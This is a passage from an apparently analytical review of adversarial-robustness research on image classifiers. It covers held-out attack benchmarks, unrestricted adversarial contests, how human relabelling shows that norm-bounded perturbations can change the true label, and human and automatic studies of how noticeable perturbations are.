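### Transformations held out from training

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts into practice Gilmer and colleagues' suggestion of testing models on families of changes kept out of training. Its benchmark, ImageNet-UA, reserves six attacks for testing: changes with a small $\ell_1$ norm, bending, changes to JPEG frequencies, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. Each attack optimises its changes to mislead the model. The fog attack, for example, searches for the pattern of fog that misleads the model most.

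Human judgement helps to set the maximum strength of each attack. Kang and colleagues stop at the point where even a model trained on that attack falls below 25% accuracy, or earlier if the images begin to confuse people. They then choose six strengths $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$ for each attack $A$ and calculate

$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

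Here $\text{Acc}$ is the model's accuracy under the attack, and $\text{ATA}$ is the best accuracy that adversarial training on the same attack achieved. A score of 100 means that the model does as well against an unfamiliar attack as a model trained specifically to resist it.

On ImageNet-100, a model with ordinary training averaged 14.0 over the six attacks, while the best model trained on $\ell_2$ changes averaged 50.7. Kang and colleagues describe this kind of transfer as "little robustness", which seems harsh for a model that does about half as well as models trained for those attacks.

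Their results for $\ell_\infty$ training are more worrying. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average over the six held-out attacks from 42.3 to 37.5, so testing only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have missed the decline.

The choice of what to hold out of training matters too. Zimmerli and colleagues found that networks trained on some masks also resisted masks made of other shapes. Five-sided and twenty-sided shapes fooled them on fewer than 16% of images, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the ordinary ResNet50. Masks in new colours fooled them much more often. If the researchers had varied only the shapes, they would have concluded that the networks could handle masks in general.

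Gilmer and colleagues don't expect testing on held-out families of transformations to protect a model from an intelligent attacker. They had in mind mostly random transformations, which mislead models less than optimised ones do. They still consider such a test more reliable than searching for the worst change in a restricted set, because a failed search may only mean that the attack was weak.

### People as referees

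*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no list of allowed changes, to test models far beyond the norm balls. The paper estimated that norm balls with a budget of 16/255 around ImageNet's test images cover about one in $10^{4494}$ of all possible images, but its formula gives about one in $10^{47354}$. Neither number is very informative, since nearly all possible images are meaningless static.

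In the contest, a model has to label a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any image, including a new photograph or, as Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, suggest, a 3D rendering. This returns to the broadest definition of an adversarial example, with the judges as the labelling oracle. The main rules are:

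- At least three people judge each image. It counts only if all of them are certain that it shows one of the two objects and not the other.
- The object must be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture.
- A single confident mistake on a valid image breaks the defence. The model may abstain on any attack, but it must correctly label 80% of a private set of ordinary images.
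- The first defence to remain unbroken for 90 days wins half of the prize money. The other half is for attackers.
- Each team may submit up to ten attack images a day, and a defender who finds an image ambiguous can appeal to a review board.

The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that search for small pixel changes and one that tries shifts and rotations. According to the contest's repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, an undefended network scored 1.6% and 4.0% against the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% against all three. Brown and colleagues had warned that success in the warm-up might mean little. They showed that adding random noise to the input and hiding the model's confidence stopped both pixel attacks completely without solving the underlying problem.

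According to an April 2020 note on the repository's front page, copied on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, the organisers were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest. But as of December 2025, the code had last been changed on 17 September 2020, according to Good First Issue, another software directory. The full contest apparently never took place, so nobody knows whether any model would have lasted 90 days. Other researchers did hold a contest for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet, which Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) describe in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*.

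### What human judgement costs

At ten images a day, a team could have 900 images judged over the 90 days, far too few for an automatic search or adversarial training. People can therefore judge the images in a test, but training the defence will probably still require some automatic rule.

Results are also hard to repeat exactly. Brown and colleagues planned to publish every image with each judge's answers, and to require new defences to withstand all earlier attacks. The published judgements could be reused, but images designed to fool one model may not fool the next, so a fair comparison would need new attacks and new judgements. A different panel might also accept different images, since one uncertain judge is enough to reject an image. SCOOTER, a protocol for human studies of altered images, can standardise the procedure, but judges may still give different answers.

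No one can prove that a model will satisfy a panel of people either, because a proof needs a mathematical description of the allowed changes. Surviving for 90 days would show only that the people who tried to break the model had failed.

These drawbacks help explain why norm balls remain popular. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about Gilmer and colleagues' paper, suggests that researchers like small perturbations because they can be defined in one short equation and require no knowledge of the application. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that measurable rules made follow-up research easier.

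### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow co-wrote the paper but disagreed with parts of it. Besides defending the study of small perturbations as basic research, he objected to the idea that a model becomes easier to attack whenever it makes mistakes on a larger share of possible inputs. He thought it mattered more how easily an attacker can find a mistake and repeat it. For example, a standard attack that takes one step in the direction of the gradient produces a single altered image for each original. Those images occupy no volume in the space of inputs, yet most undefended models misclassify them.

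Goodfellow would instead choose a model according to how often it is likely to face an attacker. If a fraction $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, a model with accuracy $a$ on unaltered images and $r$ under attack has an overall accuracy of

$$(1-p)\,a+p\,r.$$

In a 2018 comparison, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The trade-off has since improved. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the package page of *RobustBench* has $a=94.78\%$ and $r=0\%$, while the most robust model in Bunzel's catalogue has $a=93.6\%$ and $r=75.28\%$. By this formula, the robust model is the better choice once about 1.5% of inputs come from attackers. But that figure assumes every attacker stays inside the 8/255 ball, and Gilmer and colleagues mainly object that real attackers have no reason to.

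## Do bounded changes keep the true label?

When an altered image stays inside a norm ball, a robustness test counts a model's answer as right if it matches the original image's label. Tramèr and colleagues checked whether that label still applies to the altered images. They searched for small changes that alter a person's answer, whereas most attacks target a model's answer.

### The smallest change that alters the label

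For an image $x$, let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ again be the size of the smallest change that moves it into another class, not counting changes that only make it unreadable. When the norm is misaligned, a model can make errors whether its training budget is below or above $\varepsilon^*$. Suppose that $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.35 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for a handwritten 3, because a change of that size can turn it into an 8, and that shifting the 3 by one pixel is a change of size 1. A model trained to give one answer within a ball of radius 0.3 around the 3 may still misclassify the shifted 3, which lies far outside the ball. Raising the budget to 0.4 still doesn't reach the shifted 3, but the ball now contains the 8, so a model that answers "3" throughout the ball must misclassify the 8.

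The two halves of this argument differ in strength. With a budget below $\varepsilon^*$ a mistake is possible, while with a budget above it a mistake is certain. The argument also doesn't show that no classifier can get both images right, since the labelling oracle does. The trouble is that the robustness score doesn't reward such a classifier. A perfect classifier changes its answer somewhere between the 3 and the 8, so a test with a budget of 0.4 marks it wrong on the 3. Its robust accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ can't exceed

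$$\Pr_x\big[\varepsilon^*(x)>\varepsilon\big],$$

and any model that scores higher must be misclassifying some altered images. How much this matters depends on how many images have an $\varepsilon^*$ below the budgets in use, and finding that out takes human labellers.

### Asking people to relabel digits

Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because in 2020 it was the only dataset on which models could withstand large norm-bounded changes. Their automatic search compares a test digit with training digits of other classes, which it may rotate by up to 20 degrees, shift by up to six pixels, shear or resize. It picks the closest match. For the $\ell_0$ norm, it then groups the pixels where the two images differ, copies different combinations of these groups from the match into the test digit, and keeps the result that a generative model scores as most plausible. For $\ell_\infty$, it moves each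 pixel value in the test digit towards its value in the match, as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table gives the share of altered digits for which at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. For unaltered digits, the share was zero.

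| Norm and budget | Automatic search | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | – |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

(The paper's counts for the 100 $\ell_0$ digits are 55 relabelled, 34 unchanged and 18 without agreement. These add up to 107, so at least one is off.)

A per-pixel budget of 0.4 is too large for MNIST because ink is close to 1 and the background is close to 0. The attacker can fade a stroke to 0.6 and raise the background beside it to 0.4, so that the stroke nearly disappears, or draw a new stroke at 0.4. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker could turn every digit into the same uniformly grey image.

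The difference between 37% and 88% at the same budget also shows how much the automatic search misses, so its success rates are only lower bounds on the share of digits whose label can change.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested several models on the digits that people had relabelled. For each model, the table shows the usual robustness score, which uses the original labels, and how often the model agreed with people on the relabelled digits, both at a budget of 0.3. ABS and Binary-ABS are defences that compare an image with a learned model of each digit class.

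| Model | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attack, by original label | Agreement with people on relabelled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% |

The two models with the best robustness scores never gave the label that people gave. These results come from few images, because the automatic search changed only 21 labels in 100 within this perturbation limit. Even the undefended network agreed with people on only a third of these images, so robust training can't be the only cause of the disagreement.

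A second experiment used one network design and varied only the training budget, from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the budget grew. Even models trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than the undefended network did, so choosing a small budget doesn't fully avoid the problem.

The damage also extends to larger perturbations than the protection does. A model trained at 0.2 keeps only 6% accuracy under attack at 0.3, yet it misreads more of the relabelled digits at 0.3 than the undefended network does. An attack succeeds if it finds a single misclassified image in the ball, whereas the relabelled digits test whether the model reacts to a new or missing stroke.

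### A certificate for the wrong answer

The clearest failure is a certified defence from 2019, whose builders proved that it keeps at least 87% accuracy on the MNIST test set under any $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the automatic search produced within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time, according to the paper's results (the introduction says 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

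Both figures follow almost directly from the human answers. People gave new labels to 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that always keeps the original label agrees with them on the remaining 63% and 12%.

The proof is nevertheless correct. For 87% of the test digits, it establishes that

$$f(x+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.4,$$

where $y$ is the label of the unaltered digit. For these answers to be right, $\mathcal{O}(x+\delta)=y$ must also hold throughout the ball. That is a claim about people, and no step of the proof deals with it. Once somebody finds an image in the ball with a different true label, the certificate guarantees that the model gets that image wrong.

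If the 50 hand-made examples are representative, 88% of test digits have such an image within 0.4. Since 87% of test digits are certified, at least 75% must then both have such an image and be certified. A perfect classifier could score no more than about 12% at this budget, so a certified score of 87% is a sign that something is wrong.

### Why overly robust models pass ordinary tests

All of the models in the comparison above classify 99% of unaltered digits correctly, which is surprising for any that ignore real strokes. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the dataset. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so a faint 8 drawn over traces of a 3 may never appear, however many more digits are collected the same way.

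They illustrate this with a toy task. Each input has a true label $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The first feature is $x_1=z/2$, and the oracle reads the label from its sign. The second feature, $x_2$, is also $+1$ or $-1$, and in the world at large it has almost nothing to do with the label. But cleaning up the dataset removes unusual inputs, and in the data that remain

$$\Pr[x_2=z]=\tfrac12\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}.$$

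With $\alpha=0.02$, a classifier that uses only $x_2$ is right 99% of the time. Its robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.99 is also 99%, because reversing the sign of $x_2$ takes a change of at least 1. However, a change of just over 0.5 to $x_1$ reverses the true label, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.99 can still make this classifier wrong on every input.

The task also has many features that are only weakly related to the label. A classifier trained purely for accuracy uses them all, so small changes to all of them together can change its prediction while the true label stays the same.

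MNIST has features like $x_2$. In this dataset, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, even though it should have little to do with the label. Changes within a budget of 0.4 don't remove this feature, since they can only fade ink from 1 to 0.6, which is still above the threshold.

The toy task suggests fixing this by varying the irrelevant features during training, so that the model can't rely on them. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits, the models agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

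In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried training directly on relabelled digits. They first confirmed the trade-off in which adversarial training with a bound of 0.3 raised their network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 88.9%, while its agreement with people on digits that Tramèr's team had altered fell from 80.0% to 57.9%.

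Rauter and colleagues next generated 500 more altered digits with the automatic search and had ten people label them. After training on the search's own labels, the ordinary network classified only 7.9% of unaltered digits correctly, compared with 95.0% after training on the people's labels. Training on both kinds of adversarial example gave the best compromise, with 79.0% accuracy under attack and 71.0% agreement with people. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this was 13 points higher on one measure and 10 points lower on the other.

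*Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning* (2022) reports that adding a learned distance to the training objective improved accuracy on invariance examples with little loss of robustness. But the sensitivity attack in that comparison takes only a single gradient step, and resisting such a weak attack doesn't show that the trade-off has been eliminated.

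### From digits to photographs

A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is about 77 of 255 brightness levels, while the standard budget on CIFAR-10 is 8 levels. So evidence from digits alone doesn't show that photographs change class within the budgets used for them.

For ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues have examples but no human study. Covering the goldfinch with a pineapple has an $\ell_2$ size of 19, and putting a strawberry in place of a hermit crab has a size of 22. The same can happen with any photograph of a small object, because hiding a small object changes few pixels. But in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, even the farthest corner of the standard 4/255 ball is only

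$$\sqrt{3\times224^2}\times\tfrac{4}{255}\approx 6.1$$

from the centre, so both swaps lie well outside it.

They also cite three results with changes closer to the standard budgets, though still three or four times as large. An $\ell_\infty$ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and shower curtains are another ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, a change of 32/255 can move an image from one class towards another, and Sharif and colleagues misled people with changes of about 25/255. Tramèr and colleagues expected the trade-off to appear on other tasks once researchers could train strongly robust models for them.

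Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, had a model strong enough to test this on CIFAR-10 at the standard budget of 8/255. The model kept 73.71% accuracy under attack, so the attacks succeeded on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked version of each of these images, marking their confidence as high or low, and later labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, also labelled the attacked images.

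The researchers assumed that people would get all 7,371 other images right. On that assumption, the average human accuracy is 90.46%. Working backwards, the three raters must have been right on about

$$\frac{9046-7371}{2629}\approx 64\%$$

of the images that fooled the model.

Changed labels explain only part of the missing 9.5 points. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people mislabel some of them even without an attack. The raters' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the same images unaltered, so they must have mislabelled about 11% to 15% of the unaltered ones, depending on whether the 25% means percentage points. Mistakes at that rate would account for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points.

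Bartoldson and colleagues also counted how many attacked images were no longer valid, which is more useful here. An image was valid if at least two of the four raters (GPT-4 included) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of those, or about 280 images, the model and most of the human raters gave the same new label. The attack had in effect moved these images into another class, so the benchmark scores the model's answers as errors even though they match most human raters' labels. The other invalid images no longer clearly showed anything, so an oracle would probably answer $\bot$.

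The figure of 727 is rough because there were only three raters, all from the team that built the model. The true number of test images that can lose their label within 8/255 could well be higher, because the attacks were designed to fool the model, not the raters. Nobody looked for invariance examples among the 7,371 images on which the model kept its answer, which is where Tramèr's team would have looked.

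Bartoldson and colleagues also reached a figure near 90% by another route. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula for the loss. For ideal training data, it reads

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, so $E$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes. The fitted value was 0.48. They convert loss to accuracy with a straight line, $1.2575-0.7496\,L$, which gives a limit of 89.8%.

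This agreement with the human estimate is less impressive than it looks. A second formula, which they fitted to more of the training runs, gives an $E$ of 0.52, which the same line converts to 86.8%. Both values are extrapolated far beyond any existing model. By their estimate, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, while training their best model took a little over $10^{21}$.

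That model still ranks first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. A modified copy of the network keeps 75.28% accuracy under the leaderboard's standard attacks, but a stronger attack lowers this to 73.10%, which puts the copy second.

If people also stop near 90%, the best model is 26 points short of a perfect score but only about 17 points behind people. Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their model to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, leaving the gap at about 17 points. Their model got all of the dropped images wrong, so dropping them could only raise its score. Attacks on a different model would produce different altered images, which people would have to judge separately.

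### A theorem about all possible images

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that every classifier has many images near a class border, and they apply this to human labelling as well. They consider all images of $n$ by $n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels and a fixed number of brightness levels. They call a class interesting if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images. For any $c>0$, at most a fraction

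$$2e^{-2c^2}$$

of the images in an interesting class keep their label under every change to $2+c\sqrt{h}\,n$ of the values that make up the image.

For colour images the size of CIFAR-10's ($n=32$, $h=3$ and $c=2$), the formulas imply that changing about 113 of the 3,072 values, or less than 4%, is enough to move more than 99.93% of the images in any such class into another class.

The proof treats each image as a point and links two points if the images differ in exactly one value. Adding every point within about $n$ steps of a set makes the set much larger, unless it already fills most of the space. So a large share of a class can't lie more than about $n$ steps from every image outside the class. If it did, everything within about $n$ steps of those images would also belong to the class, and that would be more images than the class contains.

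Suppose a classifier sorts black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in total) by whether they have more white pixels than black. A random image has 392 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so roughly 95% of all images are within 28 pixel flips of the border between the classes. Dai and Gifford use a classifier of this kind to show that no universal bound can be much tighter than theirs.

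To apply the theorem to people, Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who gives each image on a screen one label or none. A computer stores the answers so that a repeated image always gets the same one. This procedure is a classifier, so the theorem covers it. Most possible images look like static and would get no label. The labelled images therefore make up less than half of the total and form an interesting class, so a small change can turn nearly any of them into an unlabelled one. They connect this with line drawings, where a few thin strokes are enough to add a parachute to a photograph or even to static. They conclude that a vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to every small change, which agrees with the argument from $\varepsilon^*$.

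The theorem is much less informative about photographs, because it counts all possible images equally. For every clear picture of a cat, there is an astronomical number of noisy pictures in which a person can only just make out the cat, so the theorem's "nearly all" labelled images are presumably mostly of this noisy kind. Every photograph ever taken could lie far from a border without contradicting the theorem. Dai and Gifford contrast their result with earlier results that depend on a particular mathematical model of natural images.

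The theorem also excludes nothing at the standard budgets. For 8-bit images of CIFAR-10's size, its sharper $\ell_2$ version only starts to exclude anything at changes of about 1.6, roughly three times the usual budget of 0.5. For $\ell_\infty$, the bound rises to 1, the full range from black to white.

### When people lose the image and the model doesn't

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Ali Borji, July 2026) studies changes far outside the usual budgets. It reverses the normal constraint by requiring the altered image to be at least a certain $\ell_2$ distance from the original while the model still returns the original label. The attack adjusts the image to keep the model confident in that label, and moves the image further away whenever it comes too close to the original. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy stays at 100% while the images turn into coloured noise. The table shows people's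 results in per cent.

| $\ell_2$ size of the change | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 85 | 88 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 9 | 8 |
| "Cannot tell" | 7 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 37 | 78 | 83 |

These results come from a pilot with five participants and 12 to 23 judgements for each size of change. Borji has released the images and web page for a larger study but hasn't run it. The pilot is big enough to show that people stop recognising the image at much smaller changes than the model does, but not whether the attack hides the content better than random noise, since people did about as badly with noise of the same size.

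Most of the analysis uses a second neural network in place of people. At the largest size of change, the network still recognised 49% of the images while people recognised 8%, so it overestimates how many changed images people can recognise.

Most of the heavily altered images aren't invariance adversarial examples in Tramèr's sense, because people can't recognize anything in them, rather than seeing a different class. Whether the model is making a mistake is also debatable, since it has no "cannot tell" option and outputs the picture's original label.

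The left side of the table is more relevant to the budgets in use. At a size of 2.5, five times the standard $\ell_2$ budget, people did as well as on the unaltered pictures. But Borji's attack is not designed to mislead people, and one that was might change their answers at a smaller size.

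## Do automatic scores predict what people notice?

Researchers who publish a new attack usually claim that people won't notice the changes. If the attack stays inside a small norm ball, that limit is often their only evidence. Attacks that recolour or redraw an image have no such limit, so the evidence has to come from people or an automatic score. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on these unrestricted attacks and found that many papers don't assess image quality at all, while others rely only on automatic scores. They then ran a large human study of six such attacks, which lets us compare the scores with what people notice.

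Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) argued in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* that $\ell_p$ norms don't track human judgement. They had people rate how faithful adversarial images were to the originals, and used the ratings to compare fifteen metrics that might replace the norms. *SCOOTER* instead tests whether an image looks altered to someone who has never seen the original.

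### Showing that there is no difference

A lack of statistically significant difference between people's average ratings of real and altered images doesn't show that people can't tell them apart, although this is a common argument that changes are invisible. A small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. Suppose that real images score 0.3 points higher for realism than altered ones, with a standard error of 0.25. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, since 0.3 is only 1.2 standard errors. But the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.11 to 0.71, so the gap could be zero or it could be large. Under this reasoning, recruiting fewer people makes it easier to conclude that an attack is invisible.

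An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the gap is too large, and the data have to rule this out. Let $\mu_{\text{real}}$ and $\mu_{\text{alt}}$ be the average ratings of real and altered images, and let $D=\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{alt}}$. With a margin of 0.2 points, the data must reject both

$$D<-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad D>0.2.$$

Researchers test each of these separately and claim equivalence only if they can reject both at the 5% level, which means the whole 90% interval must lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The small study above fails this test. A larger study with a gap of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.05 would pass, because its interval runs from −0.03 to 0.13. A very large study could find a statistically significant gap of 0.1 and still pass, since the gap is within the margin.

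### How the study worked

Fazlija and colleagues recruited participants online and screened them for colour vision, because many unrestricted attacks change colours. Participants then had to pick out the altered image in at least five of six practice pairs. In the main study, they saw 106 images one at a time and rated each from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were untouched ImageNet photographs, fifty came from a single attack, and six were attention checks, such as an image with written instructions to choose a particular answer.

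Across the six attacks, 346 people passed all the checks. They gave 17,300 ratings to real photographs and another 17,300 to altered ones. Each person rated a random selection of images, so the statistical model accounts for differences between selections.

Fazlija and colleagues derived the margin of 0.2 from the ratings themselves. They drew 50 million random groups of 50 people from each of the first three experiments and calculated each group's average rating of the real photographs. In the experiment where the groups varied most, the averages ran from 0.75 to 1.11. The margin therefore reflects how much the ratings depend on who is in the group, rather than how large a gap an attack can leave before people notice it.

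An attack could also pass while producing some obvious fakes, because the test compares averages. Suppose real photographs average 0.9 and everyone rates an obvious fake −2. If one altered image in twenty is an obvious fake and the rest look as real as the photographs, the attack's average is only 0.145 below that of the photographs.

### No attack came close

Three of the attacks change colours. SemanticAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, trying up to 1,000 times. cAdv recolours parts of the picture with a colourising network, and NCF (Natural Color Fool) gives each region colours that are realistic for what it shows. The other three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. DiffAttack changes the model's internal representation of a photograph, AdvPP samples images that stay close to the original's meaning, and ACA searches the diffusion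 model's internal space for an image that fools the classifier.

The combined score in the table adds up points from eight automatic metrics. On each metric, the best of the six attacks gets five points and the worst gets none. TOPIQ is one of the eight, and higher TOPIQ values mean better image quality. The last column gives the share of altered images that the vision-language model GPT-4o rated negatively.

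| Attack | Success against the classifier | People's rating, altered | People's rating, real | Combined score | TOPIQ | Spotted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 17 | 0.36 | 29% |
| SemanticAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 21 | 0.46 | 89% |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 11 | 0.28 | 61% |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 21 | 0.39 | 89% |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 19 | 0.30 | 90% |
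| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 31 | 0.35 | 95% |

Every attack failed the equivalence test. The smallest gap, for AdvPP, was 1.11 points, more than five times the margin, so the exact choice of margin doesn't affect the result. The papers that introduced DiffAttack and ACA used only automatic scores to assess image quality.

Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh attack, a variant of the method that won a 2021 contest for unrestricted attacks on ImageNet. Another 50 people rated its images −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for real photographs. This gap is slightly smaller than AdvPP's, but the attack also failed, and it fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of images.

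The ratings of real photographs also depend on which attack's images appear alongside them. People were less sure that untouched photographs were real when the altered ones were harder to spot, as with AdvPP and ACA. They also took more than eight seconds per image, compared with about six in the colour experiments. The gap between the ratings of real and altered images is therefore a better basis for comparing attacks than the rating of altered images alone. For example, SemanticAdv's images got a higher rating than ACA's, but ACA has the smaller gap (1.87 points against 1.98).

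Fazlija and colleagues' table suggests that the attacks that were more successful against the classifier also tended to be more visible to people. When the six attacks are ranked by success and by people's ratings of the altered images, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.83. Six attacks are too few to establish a general rule, but the results don't support the paper's conclusion that an attack's success doesn't correlate with how hard it is for people to notice.

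### The scores for the same images

The combined score ranks NCF first by a wide margin, although people found NCF's images the easiest to identify as altered. It ranks AdvPP and ACA, the two attacks with the smallest gaps, last. The ranking correlates at about −0.55 with people's ratings of the altered images.

Part of this apparent failure of automatic scores may be an artefact of how many images each attack contributed. Seven of the eight metrics compare the whole set of altered images with the whole set of real ones, rather than each altered image with its original. One of them, the Fréchet distance, compares the average and spread of a neural network's features in the two sets, and it tends to come out too high when a set is small. The altered sets contained only successful attacks, so NCF had about 2,700 images and AdvPP had 241. Their Fréchet distances were 147 and 1,865, where lower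 is better. NCF also came first on coverage, which measures how many real images have an altered image nearby in feature space, but high coverage is also easier to achieve with more images. An attack that succeeds more often may therefore score better on these metrics without looking any more realistic.

Scores for whole sets would be poorly suited to the task even with equal numbers of images. A strangely red lizard is still recognisably a lizard, so a network trained to represent what pictures show may give it much the same features as the original, even though a person will notice the colour at once.

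TOPIQ avoids the problem of set size because it is a full-reference metric, which compares each altered image with its own original. It is a neural network that weights distortions according to what the picture shows. Its ranking of the six attacks is closer to people's, but the correlation is only about 0.37. It gives almost the same score to AdvPP and NCF, the attacks with the smallest and largest gaps.

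Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 full-reference metrics, including LPIPS, SSIM and TOPIQ, on individual images. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between each metric's scores and people's average ratings. A value of 1 means the scores and ratings put the images in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

TOPIQ was the best metric for four of the six attacks, but its correlation was only 0.46 for SemanticAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and below 0.14 for the other four, including a slightly negative value for cAdv. No other metric was reliable either. SSIM, for example, had the lowest correlation of the 15 metrics on SemanticAdv, at 0.07.

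Some of these correlations would be low even for a good metric. NCF's images received 3,050 ratings spread over 1,839 pictures, fewer than two per picture, and DiffAttack and ACA had only slightly more than two. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which limits how well any metric can predict them. NCF's ratings also had little variation to predict, since people rated most of its images as clearly altered.

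AdvPP is a fairer test because each of its images got about ten ratings and the average rating was far from the end of the scale. The best metric for this attack, TOPIQ, still had a correlation of only 0.10. So the metrics barely predicted which images people would find suspicious for the attack that was hardest to spot.

### GPT-4o as the judge

A human study of one attack costs about £215, so a reliable automatic judge would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions based on those for human participants and had it rate each image separately on the same scale. Rating nearly 3,000 images costs about $4.90.

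GPT-4o correctly rated 95.8% of the real photographs positively and about 90% of the images from four attacks negatively. Ranking the attacks by how often GPT-4o missed them gives a correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings, much higher than the combined score or TOPIQ gives.

GPT-4o did worst on AdvPP, the attack where a judge is most needed. It spotted only 29% of AdvPP's images and gave them an average rating of +0.50, so it leaned towards calling them real. People gave the same images an average of −0.52. A researcher who relied on GPT-4o alone would have badly overestimated how realistic AdvPP's images look to people.

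GPT-4o is still useful as a first check. If it flags most of an attack's images and few real ones, the changes are probably visible and a human study may be unnecessary. People might still notice changes that it misses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model may well spot more, but a researcher would need to compare its judgments with people's on subtle attacks, since detecting obvious changes is little evidence of detecting subtle ones.

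### Looking altered and looking different

Participants in *SCOOTER* saw single images, so they couldn't judge whether an altered image matched its original. This setup is closest to Gilmer and colleagues' category of non-suspicious input, which only has to look real to a person. Changing a beige wall to pale green in a photograph is a visible change, but a viewer who never saw the original has no reason to suspect it.

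Conversely, an unusual filter on an old, unaltered photograph may look like tampering. Fazlija and colleagues removed photographs with visible filters, watermarks or coloured borders, and warned participants that the real images were old and sometimes badly lit. Real photographs still averaged only about 0.9 out of 2 across the six experiments.

The low correlations are weaker evidence against LPIPS or TOPIQ than they appear, because a full-reference metric measures the distance from an original that participants never saw. A metric that perfectly predicted the differences people notice side by side would still give the green wall a large distance, even though people who saw only that photograph would rate it as real. The correlations show that these metrics can't replace a test of whether an image looks suspicious, but they don't measure how well the metrics predict what people notice when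 comparing two images.

Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 does come from such comparisons, but it relates averages over groups of images, and the groups ranged from weak to strong versions of each attack. Stronger changes are easier to see and also have larger LPIPS distances, which helps produce a high correlation. *SCOOTER* ran each attack with one group of settings and tested how well the metrics ranked individual images within that attack. A metric can predict group averages well and still rank individual images badly.

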